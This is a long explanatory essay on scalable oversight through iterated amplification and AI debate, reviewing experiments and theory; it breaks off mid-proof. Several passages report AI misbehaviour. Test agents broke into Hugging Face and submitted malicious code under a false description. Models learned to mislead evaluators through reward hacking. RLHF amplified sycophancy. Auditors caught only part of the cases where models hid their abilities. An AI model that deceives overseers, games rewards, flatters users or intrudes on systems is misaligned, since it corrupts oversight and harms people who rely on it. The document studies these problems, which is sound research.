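# Iterated amplification and AI debate: how far they extend human oversight, and whether they bring out the truth

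## Why some AI answers are too hard for people to judge

Iterated amplification and AI debate are two proposed methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably check by themselves. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, helped propose both methods in 2018. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current AI model, and developers then train the model to give the resulting answers directly. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a person judges which one wins. The hope is that the right kind of AI help will let people soundly judge work that they could not judge alone.

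AI agents can produce more material than people have time to read, as an investigation in the summer of 2026 showed. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research, for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Because three people cannot read that much in six days, they gave most of the reading to other AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

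The investigators acknowledged that they had limited trust in the result. The analysis agents made errors that nobody caught for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure. They also tended to side with whichever agent they were reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocuous description, the analysis agent did not say explicitly that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis, although the investigators noticed no case of this. Spot checks were of limited help because short excerpts made little sense without context and the analysis was more than a thousand pages long.

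Measuring how well AI reads such transcripts requires people to have read them first. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) ran several models on transcripts that human reviewers had already labeled. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and around 80% of the cases in which a model hid its abilities. Trying to catch the rest produced many more false alarms. The Hugging Face investigators had no such labels to check against, and people will have them less often as AI does a larger share of the world's work.

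### How a verdict becomes a reward

A wrong verdict during training changes the model, which is worse than the wrong sentence an investigator puts in a report after misreading a transcript.

The usual way of training on human feedback follows Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who taught simulated robots and game-playing agents without giving them a score. A person watches two clips of the agent's behavior, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these picks. It gives each clip a number r, and the predicted probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B is

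P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Training adjusts the numbers until the predicted probabilities fit the person's recorded choices as closely as possible. Meanwhile, the agent learns by trial and error to behave in whatever way earns the highest predicted reward. The method needs little human time. For example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

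Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Random errors make the reward noisier but don't favor any particular wrong behavior. Raters cause more trouble when they repeatedly err in the same direction, as happened in this project. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. They could do so because they knew what a real grasp looked like.

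In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyzed such a drift mathematically for the case where a model agrees with a user's false belief. In their idealized account, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim half of the time, and raters' habits have led the reward model to give 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. The model will then agree 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% at β = 3. In general, agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(βr) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the correcting ones. Under light training, comparing the two average rewards is enough.

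Training will barely change a model that almost never agrees with the false claim to begin with, because it multiplies a tendency the model already has. It also strengthens the bias without creating it, so the reward, which here comes from the raters, is the place to look for the bias's source. When a computer can check the answer, with a test suite or a proof checker, a biased reward is a mistake in the specification that someone can fix. But a reward learned from people's preferences can be biased even when every step of the procedure has worked as designed.

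OpenAI appears to have seen this effect in a product. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its training signals included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

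### True answers and convincing answers

An answer can look true to the person judging it without being true. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this gap in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human evaluation. Then they asked paid evaluators to judge outputs from before and after the training. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and ten minutes to judge a program.

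After training, people approved of the outputs more often, by 6 to 9 percentage points on the passages and 14 on the programs, but the share of correct outputs hardly changed. On the passages, with a reward model built for that task, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The acceptance rate for wrong programs rose by 18 points. Wen and colleagues had noticed that their evaluators typically tried a program on two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed the evaluators' own tests but were still partly wrong, and that were harder to read. On the passages, it learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well by exploiting errors in its reward instead of doing the task.

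The judges had only three minutes with a long passage, while the people who established the correct answers had read it without a time limit. The experiment therefore shows what happens when judges are rushed on questions that people can answer given enough time. But a question can also be too hard for every available judge, however long they take. Approval rates would then look just as good, and there would be no known correct answers to compare them with.

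### Checking a piece instead of the whole

Amplification and debate are both based on the observation that a person may be able to check a small piece of a problem even when they can't judge the whole. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates this with the board game Go. If the program AlphaZero proposes a move, only a player about as strong can tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show the best reply, the first copy can answer that, and so on until the end of the game, when even a beginner can count the score.

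Most questions have no final score, so people have to find pieces of the answer that they can check. The slides *Iterated Amplification and Debate* use the security of a large computer network as an example. Nobody can assess every detail at once, but people can split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways these attacks might interact. They can split each of these further, until someone only has to decide whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious. This splitting is called decomposition. Amplification combines the answers to the pieces into an answer to the whole question. A debate follows only one path through the pieces, toward the one the two sides disagree about, and leaves the rest unexamined.

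Either method could go wrong. Answers to the pieces may not settle the whole question, the person may misjudge a piece, or a skilled debater may steer the argument toward a misleading piece. Most of the later research has therefore focused on two questions. The first is how far beyond unaided human judgment a method still gives reliable verdicts. That distance is the method's reach, and the point where its verdicts stop being reliable is its horizon. The second is whether the side arguing for the truth wins when the other side argues against it.

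### Some terms from game theory and complexity theory

Debate is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, because only one debater can win the judge's verdict. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three moves at random with equal chances. A proof that honesty wins "at equilibrium" therefore concerns debaters who have already found their best strategies, and a real training run may stop well short of that.

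Complexity classes group problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. One such problem is deciding whether a number is prime.

NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it may take to find one. A large sudoku is a standard example, but a recent mathematical result shows the gap between finding and checking more clearly. The notoriously difficult Jacobian conjecture held, roughly, that if a map built from polynomials can be undone near every point, then it can be undone everywhere. On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable. To check it,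 one calculates a determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and confirms that the map gives the same output for three different points. Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the verification is extremely quick, while a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) contains a computer-checked proof of the counterexample, dated the day of the announcement.

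As far as anyone knows, PSPACE is larger still. It contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially and no limit on time. One example is counting the primes below a given 300-digit number. A computer could check the numbers one at a time, remembering little more than the current number and the count so far, but this would take something like 10^300 steps.

Irving and colleagues used these classes as an analogy for kinds of supervision, with the human judge as the polynomial-time computer. If people can do a task themselves, the AI can imitate them, which corresponds to P. If they can't do it but can recognize success, as with the robot's backflip, they can train the AI with feedback, which corresponds to NP. Irving and colleagues argued that debate could in principle reach PSPACE.

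An oracle is a black box that answers one kind of question in a single step. Christiano and colleagues replaced the human rater in some runs with an oracle that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. In proofs about debate, the oracle often stands for a person and returns that person's verdict on one small question. Such a proof is informative about real judges to the extent that their verdicts resemble the oracle's.

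### Testing oversight while experts can still check it

If an AI system were better than everyone at a task, no one could tell whether a method for supervising it had produced the right verdicts. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. Cotra's example was whether people with no medical training and no access to the medical literature could get a language model to give only sound medical advice.

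Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of specialized exam questions, and QuALITY, a set of questions about short stories. Participants had five minutes for each story, which would take fifteen to thirty minutes to read. Alone, they got 57% right on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY. After chatting with an assistant they knew to be unreliable, they scored up to 36 percentage points higher, and about 10 points higher than the assistant alone.

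Each task had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues dropped one from each because that person did better alone than the model did. This is defensible, since someone who outperforms the model cannot stand in for an overseer less capable than the model, but it leaves four people per task. A more basic limitation of every sandwiching experiment is that it can only test a method on tasks where some expert can judge the answers, so we can only extrapolate to tasks that no expert can judge.

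A chat assistant of this kind is also a fairly gentle test, because it makes mistakes without any incentive to mislead, whereas a debater assigned the wrong answer has every reason to make the best case for it. If judges do better after a debate than when answering alone, they may simply have learned facts from a well-informed AI, and the contest may have contributed nothing. Experimenters therefore usually add a condition called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge for one assigned answer, right or wrong. The judge still hears from a capable and possibly misleading AI, but no opponent exposes its errors, so a difference between debate and consultancy is better evidence that the opponent matters. This comparison favors debate, however. If the adviser must defend the wrong one of two answers half the time, a judge who always believes the adviser will do no better than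 chance. Real advisers choose which answer to defend, and a good one would usually choose correctly. Debate can therefore beat consultancy by a wide margin and still be no better than asking a reasonably honest model for its opinion.

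## Iterated amplification, from the 2018 proposal to later tests

In iterated amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, and the model then learns to give those answers on its own. This makes it a better helper, so the next round of joint answers can be better too. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed this method for tasks that one person can neither carry out nor judge, such as designing a transit system.

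### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues write H for the person and X for the model. Together, the person and copies of the model form a slower but more capable system, Amplify(H, X). To answer a question Q, the person thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help, and a copy of X answers it. The person reads the answer and asks another question, up to a fixed number of questions, k, then uses the k answers to answer Q.

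At first X answers at random, so the person can correctly answer only the questions they could have answered alone. X learns to copy these answers. The person can then answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones for X, and X learns to answer the harder questions directly. Researchers call this copying step distillation because it turns the slow work of a whole team into a single quick answer.

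Training needs far more answers than a person has time to give. A second model, H′, therefore learns to imitate the person's part, and four processes run side by side:

1. The person answers some questions with help from X, while the software records every subquestion and answer.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict what the person would ask next and how they would combine the answers.
3. H′ and X answer many more questions together, without the person.
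4. X learns to predict the final answers from the questions alone.

One of the tasks in the paper is to apply a permutation many times. A permutation is a fixed rearrangement, like a machine that always shuffles 64 cards in the same way. Let σ(x) be the position to which one shuffle moves the card in position x. Suppose we want to know where the card in position 5 will be after eight shuffles. Eight shuffles are four shuffles followed by four more, so

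σ⁸(5) = σ⁴(σ⁴(5)).

One copy of X answers where a card in position 5 will be after four shuffles. If it answers 41, another copy answers where a card in position 41 will be after four shuffles. If that answer is 17, then 17 is also the answer to the original question of where a card in position 5 will be after eight shuffles.

X can answer questions about four shuffles because it learned to do so earlier from pairs of questions about two. H can answer questions about two shuffles without X by looking up the result of each one. Once X has learned to answer questions about eight shuffles directly, a question about sixteen also takes only two subquestions. Without distillation, the number of look-ups would double each time the number of shuffles doubled, from eight to sixteen to thirty-two.

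A person can split the question this way without seeing the whole permutation. Christiano and colleagues hope the same is true of a question about, say, the risks in a hundred-page design document.

### An endless team of helpers

Suppose for a moment that distillation is perfect and happens in separate rounds. After one round, X answers as the person would alone. After two, it answers as the person would with k helpers, each a copy of the same person. After three, each helper has k helpers too. After n rounds X stands in for a team of

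1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹

people. With three subquestions each and ten rounds, the team has 29,524 members.

Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". HCH's answer to a question is the answer a person would give in a limited time if they could ask HCH subquestions. Nobody can build HCH, because it needs an endless supply of copies of one person, but the idea helps distinguish two possible failures. HCH itself might give bad answers, if some problems can't be solved by people who each see only a small part of them. Or HCH might give good answers, but the trained model might not resemble it.

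The training loop is close to expert iteration, the method behind the Go program AlphaZero. AlphaZero's network suggests moves, a slow search looks ahead to find better ones, and the network learns to predict what the search will choose. If the search favors a bad move, AlphaZero loses games, and training corrects the mistake. Amplification has no outside score like the result of a game, so the standard for a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines the answers.

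This is partly deliberate. A person comparing two transit systems might ask about the usefulness, cost and risks of each. Deciding whether a lower cost makes up for serving some neighborhoods badly is a value judgment, and Christiano and colleagues hope X will learn such judgments along with the facts. However, X will also learn any mistake the person regularly makes, and unlike a game-playing system, it won't lose games that would reveal the mistake.

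The same kind of loop could be used solely to make models more capable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points to AlphaGo Zero, which after 36 hours of this training surpassed the version that had trained for months and beaten Lee Sedol. It suggests that language models might also improve a lot by learning to give directly the answers they first reached by extended reasoning. It also warns that outsiders might then know less about the best current models. Such a loop is a method of supervision only if people also have good reason to trust the stronger model's answers.

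### What the method assumes

Iterated amplification requires tasks that people can split into parts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) assumes that people can identify clear smaller components of a given piece of a task, and that they can do very small pieces themselves. The splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a system working together do only 10% better than one copy, the system still has something to learn from them.

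In support of this assumption, Christiano and colleagues note that organizations often achieve far more than any individual, despite office politics and conflicting interests that copies of X wouldn't have. This is some evidence for the method, but weaker than it first appears. The members of a good organization usually know what the project is for and can read about parts of it they don't work on, while a helper in amplification may see only one small question.

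Each step must also be safe and accurate. The person has to ask sensible questions and combine the answers correctly, and the copies of X have to be trying to help. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account, describes the aim as building arbitrarily powerful assistants that only try to help their operators. If a powerful copy of X had another goal, it could give a misleading answer that the person could not check. Honest mistakes could also build up across a large tree of questions.

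Finally, distillation must copy the amplified answers faithfully. Copying usually loses some accuracy, so the gain from amplification has to be larger than that loss in every round. The training questions must also cover all the subquestions that come up, in addition to the questions people care about. Even a successful copy is hard to inspect, because training discards the tree of subquestions and X may arrive at its answers by a quite different route, perhaps by treating the problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage, since solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. But a judge then gets the final answer without the steps that were meant to make it checkable.

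### Five puzzles and no people

The 2018 experiments used five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly. In each, X received a large set of facts and answered questions about them.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Where is x after between 2 and 63 applications? | Apply the permutation half as many times, twice | 7,000 |
| Chain of definitions | What is the value of x, defined as f(y, z)? | Find y, find z, look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
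| Labeled trees | What is the label of the tree that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first step toward y, ask how far it is from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard sum | What do the values of f add up to for inputs that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*0? | Replace the first wildcard with 0 and then with 1, add the two sums | 10,000 |

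For each puzzle in these experiments, Christiano and colleagues wrote a program that split the questions correctly and used it in place of H. The smallest questions, such as the result of a single shuffle, automatically received the right answer. No human split questions, combined answers or judged anything. OpenAI said that using a person would introduce complications and that it planned to do so later.

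OpenAI compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which a model sees the correct answer to every training question. Both methods solved the puzzles, though amplification used about twice the computation per question and, at worst, modestly more training steps. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed none beyond the look-ups. Amplification called the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times, because H′ had to learn how to split questions, not how to solve them. The experiments met OpenAI's aim of matching supervised learning with less information.

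On the permutation task, X was always somewhat less accurate than the combined system it was imitating. The combined system needed several correct answers from X to produce one of its own, so it was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than X was on questions one level easier. Even so, X kept improving as the puzzles grew from 8 elements to 64.

The experiments therefore support the assumption about distillation, because they show that the loop can be stable even though its target keeps changing and nothing outside it scores the answers. They can't support the other two assumptions, because the program was designed to split problems correctly. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real problems.

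### People who each saw one piece

Ought, a nonprofit research lab, tested factored cognition using people in place of AI models. Factored cognition is Ought's (2018) name for splitting the work of answering a hard question into small pieces, each done by someone who doesn't know the big picture. Some problems can be split this way. In a trial described in *solving math problems by relay*, one problem required a fast test for whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

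In Ought's early experiments, participants split a task, passed the pieces on and assembled the results. They soon found that most interesting tasks required extremely large trees of subtasks, as Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) recounts. In March 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers, reasoning that checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

In the new experiments, a judge decided what a music critic thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it gave competing answers. One was honest, and the other tried to get a wrong answer accepted. Neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts answered each one, and a new judge chose between their answers in the same way.

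Ought reported that it had not yet shown this to work reliably. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, without producing an answer. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as participants played to win, but both participants and its own staff had trouble devising them. Ought got trees to finish by letting the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest, which made the exercise much more like a debate.

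Ought (2020) then tried something simpler in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the subclaims. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If the judges found any step too weak, the procedure rejected the whole claim.

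The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. When judges saw the steps of the full argument, the procedure accepted 10 of the true claims and only 1 of the false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Accuracy was 65% when judges saw a shorter version with quotations but no subclaims. It was 55% when they saw only the claim and were guessing, as they should have been.

These figures make the method look better than it is, because Ought chose the cutoffs for each version after seeing the data. Two other settings for the full arguments gave 59% and 55%. The choice of cutoff mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Ought called the method brittle. The experiment also couldn't establish that the full arguments worked better than the short ones. This comparison matters most for how far amplification can reach, because that depends on further splitting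 continuing to help.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. Other remarks, such as a mention that one of the group had graduated from college, made this clear to anyone who read the whole review, but they were scattered and hard to fit into one short quotation.

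In another case, the claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims covered the film's politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history, and the judges didn't notice that none of the evidence concerned the political statement in particular. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so they had no way to point out that evidence was missing. Debate researchers soon encountered a harder version of this problem in obfuscated arguments, whose flaws even the honest side can't locate.

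Some of these problems could be fixed, for example by allowing rebuttals in the expert's own words, as Ought proposed. Ought also expected larger trees to help with meaning spread over a long passage. It eventually turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant, and to language models that split up reasoning tasks. A reader later commented on Evans's announcement of the film-review experiment, posted on the forum LessWrong, to ask what had happened to the work and what this implied for the approach.

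### When the person makes mistakes

Unlike Ought's judges, who made many mistakes, the program in the 2018 experiments made none. A natural next step was to add errors to the program and see whether the loop reduced or multiplied them. *Announcing the Farlamp project* describes such a study, which Richard Möhn began with funding from Christiano. Möhn and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, had adapted the 2018 code so that others could run it. Möhn planned to add errors to the existing system first, then repeat the test with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards.

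It led only to small first experiments with a tiny model on easy tasks. In one encouraging result, the model became more reliable than the combined system that taught it. This can happen when the teacher's errors are random, but not when the teacher always makes the same error. If a teacher gives the right answer nine times out of ten and varied wrong answers otherwise, a student who learns the most common answer will be right every time. Möhn considered most of the other results uninformative and left the field in 2020.

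### Summaries of whole novels

OpenAI later ran a large test with human feedback. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize novels. Their paid labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary, so collecting judgments of whole summaries would have been very slow.

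Instead, a program cut each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens. The model summarized every passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, and so on until it had a single summary of the book, usually after three rounds of combining. The model learned from example summaries that labelers wrote and from their comparisons of pairs of its own summaries. Each writing or comparison task took a labeler less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarize a book.

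Wu and colleagues describe this as a form of iterated amplification, although it leaves out two parts of the 2018 proposal. The program split every book in the same fixed way, so no person had to decide what to ask. They also did not distill the process into a model that goes straight from book to summary. GPT-3 could not have done this because it could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The experiment still tested whether people can train a model on a large task by judging only its pieces.

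To grade the results, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. The labelers' summaries sometimes got the same scores, but they were much better on average.

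The model often confused characters or listed events without connecting them into a larger story. One summary of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir, never mentioned his presidency. Splitting the text can itself cause errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model summarized this as a marriage proposal because it was given too little of the chapter to make the meaning clear.

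The labelers could not easily catch such an error later, because they compared each summary only with the text that the model had summarized. One level up, that text already contained the marriage proposal, so a summary that repeated it would count as accurate. Every judgment in the tree could therefore be sound even though the book summary was wrong. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that letting labelers consult the original might have helped. They chose the simpler arrangement partly because their models could read so little text at once.

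Some information may never enter the tree. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and love or resentment may build up through details that are each too small for a chapter summary. A splitter given a specific question to look for might do better. In a small trial using questions about 100 stories, Wu and colleagues added the relevant question at every step of the summarizing. The resulting text gave the correct answer to 29 of the questions, against 10 for ordinary summaries, but the model had to go through the whole tree again for each question.

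A model trained on all levels of the tree summarized whole books about as well as one trained only on the opening part of each book's tree, and further training on all levels made it noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug. They did notice that labelers agreed with each other less when working from less coherent summaries. Human feedback therefore became less reliable toward the top of the tree, where people most needed the help.

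Later models can read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need it split into sections. Human labelers still need the split because reading the whole book takes them as long as before. The tree of summaries also helps them check the result, since someone who doubts a statement in the final summary can often trace it down to the original passage.

### Critiques of critiques

A more recent idea adds layers of evaluation without splitting the question into parts. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, suggest that judging a critique may be easier than writing one. A mathematical proof can be hard to review from scratch, but a critique already identifies the steps that matter. If critiques of critiques are easier still to judge, people could judge them even when they could not judge the original work directly.

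They tested this with 32 college graduates on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, including English reading, high-school math and visual puzzles. Some participants answered the questions. Others read two answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Others read two of these critiques and the original answers, then wrote a critique of the critiques and gave their own answer. On the math questions, accuracy rose from 66% for the first answers to 83% after critiques and 91% after critiques of critiques. A further level of critique, tested on two of the sets, raised math accuracy to 94%.

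However, each level draws on more people's work, so one would expect some improvement. Wen, Lou and colleagues accounted for this by comparing each level with a majority vote that took about the same total effort. A critique of critiques rests on five pieces of work, so they compared it with a vote among five independent answers. Across the five sets, critiques of critiques beat single answers by about 16 percentage points on average but beat the vote by only about 4.5. On the visual puzzles, the difference was a single question. The layers do seem to help, but most of the apparent gain comes from having more people work on each question.

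The more relevant test for oversight had people judge AI models. Participants evaluated answers and critiques from two of Alibaba's open Qwen models, on math and English questions that were too hard for most of them. On the math questions, people alone got 44% right and the larger model got 63%. People who read the model's critiques of its own answers got 70%, better than either alone. At the next level, where they read its critiques of critiques, they fell back to 66%. Accuracy also dipped at that level with the smaller model, on both subjects. These drops are only a few points, but they don't support the hope that each new level makes judging easier.

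The most likely reason is that the models were poor at the higher levels. When Wen, Lou and colleagues had AI models do all the evaluating, they found notable limitations in the models' critiques of critiques. Much stronger models exist now and may do better, but they may also be better at defending a wrong answer. This experiment did not test that, because the models had no incentive to mislead anyone.

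### Models that split the questions

Amplification originally relied on people to split the questions. Christiano and colleagues expected to hand over some of this work once X, the model being trained, was sophisticated enough, and researchers have since moved in that direction. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that having people split tasks is hard to scale to complex ones. It proposes training reasoning models to break tasks into parts that a human-level AI can solve, while keeping people involved.

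Models have become much better at splitting questions into steps. In 2019 Ought trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to split estimation questions, such as how many cells there are in a tiny frog, which can be answered by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. GPT-2's steps matched those of people only 15% of the time. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) checked 120 splits made by a much larger Qwen model and found 103 of them valid. The two measures differ, since a split can be valid without matching a person's, but the improvement is clear. About one split in seven was still invalid, even though the questions needed only a few steps. Splitting a question also didn't supply facts that the model had never learned, although it did help the model signal when it lacked them.

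*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compared small models that run on a local machine with much larger ones, including Claude Opus and Claude Fable. On four of five tasks, accuracy no longer depended on model size once software had taken over part of the work and split up the rest. The fifth task, which nobody found a way to split, was to name an unlabeled shape from a description of it. The local models scored between 67% and 89% on that task, while Opus and Fable scored 100%. The paper tested capability, not oversight, but a judge would face the same obstacle and would have to trust the model on any step that they couldn't check or split further.

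Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to get help without splitting the task. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses specialists who can't identify the right answer but can rule out wrong ones within their own field. A cardiologist, for instance, might be unable to diagnose a patient but could rule out a heart problem. These judgments provide less information than a correct answer, but they don't require anyone to understand the whole problem.

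Researchers have tested debate far more often than amplification. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) cites five experimental studies of debate from 2023 and 2024, but only the 2018 proposal for iterated amplification. Ought used people in place of models, Wu and colleagues split tasks in a fixed way and did not use distillation, and Wen, Lou and colleagues did not train a model on the resulting judgments. None of the experiments described here that involved people ran the complete loop, in which a person splits questions, a model learns from the combined answers, and the process repeats.

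## Debate as proposed in 2018

In amplification, a person has to think of the subquestions that would expose a mistake. Debate gives that task to two AI systems that compete for a judge's verdict. Irving and colleagues came up with the idea while trying to understand amplification better.

### The rules

The two debaters, Alice and Bob, see the same question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge, who might be told to choose whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

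Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind. The example shows the form of a debate but not the best play, because a stronger Alice would have anticipated Bob's last reply and made a better argument.

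Some of the rules would be strange in a conversation. If Alice changes her answer to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was already a good enough reply to Alaska. A debater also needs to expose only one false statement to win, even if the opponent made several. In human debating contests, debaters lose points for leaving an argument unanswered. These rules keep a debate on the single point that the two sides most disagree about. But judges may find the rules hard to follow. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading point, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge may still want to side with Bob.

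Alice and Bob can be copies of the same model, which learns by playing against itself. As the model gets better at finding flaws, it also has to get better at giving answers without them. As with the robot's backflip, a reward model can stand in for the person in most training games. After training, developers can skip the debate and just ask for an answer. They hope the model has learned to open with answers it could defend.

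The 2018 rules let both debaters give the same answer, so neither is forced to lie. Other versions assign each debater a side. In remarks that Zach Stein-Perlman posted online, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described one in which developers sample two outputs for a task and two AIs debate which is better, each arguing for its assigned output. One of them may then have to defend an output it would not have chosen.

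### Why lying might be harder

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This conjecture is about judges as well as debaters, and Irving and colleagues wrote that only experiments can show whether it is true in a given setting. One argument for it is that a lie has to fit with everything else the judge can find out, so a liar often has to invent more lies to protect it. But a falsehood may take one sentence to state and a long explanation to refute, or the judge may already believe it. Researchers later studied the second problem using judges who already held opinions.

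The judge doesn't always need to understand the subject. Suppose Alice claims that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong, and names the lemma with the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute until one small inference is left, which may use terms the judge has never seen. For example, if both sides agree that A is the left adjoint of B, that there is only one B, and that nothing has more than one left adjoint, the judge can conclude that there is only one A without knowing what a left adjoint is. Alice cannot keep moving the dispute to earlier statements, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is.

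Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. People may be bad at checking logic in unfamiliar words, and a debater might slip in a step that only looks valid. Some conclusions also don't depend on any one step. For example, a doctor may diagnose a patient from ten weak signs. Debaters could state how confident they are in each sign and let the opponent attack any overstatement, but the judge would still need to know how to combine the signs.

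Many questions will be too hard to settle in a debate of reasonable length. The judge should therefore reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if they can defend the admission. Alice could argue, for instance, that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska could offset. If judges accept ignorance too readily, debaters will always claim it and debate will be useless.

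### From one statement to PSPACE

To show how debate could in principle answer any question in PSPACE, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with H, a polynomial-time algorithm that makes no mistakes. H takes the question q and the debaters' statements as input and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, both with unlimited computing power. The proof lengthens the debate one statement at a time.

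1. Without any statements, the judge has to compute H(q) alone. This covers the problems in P.
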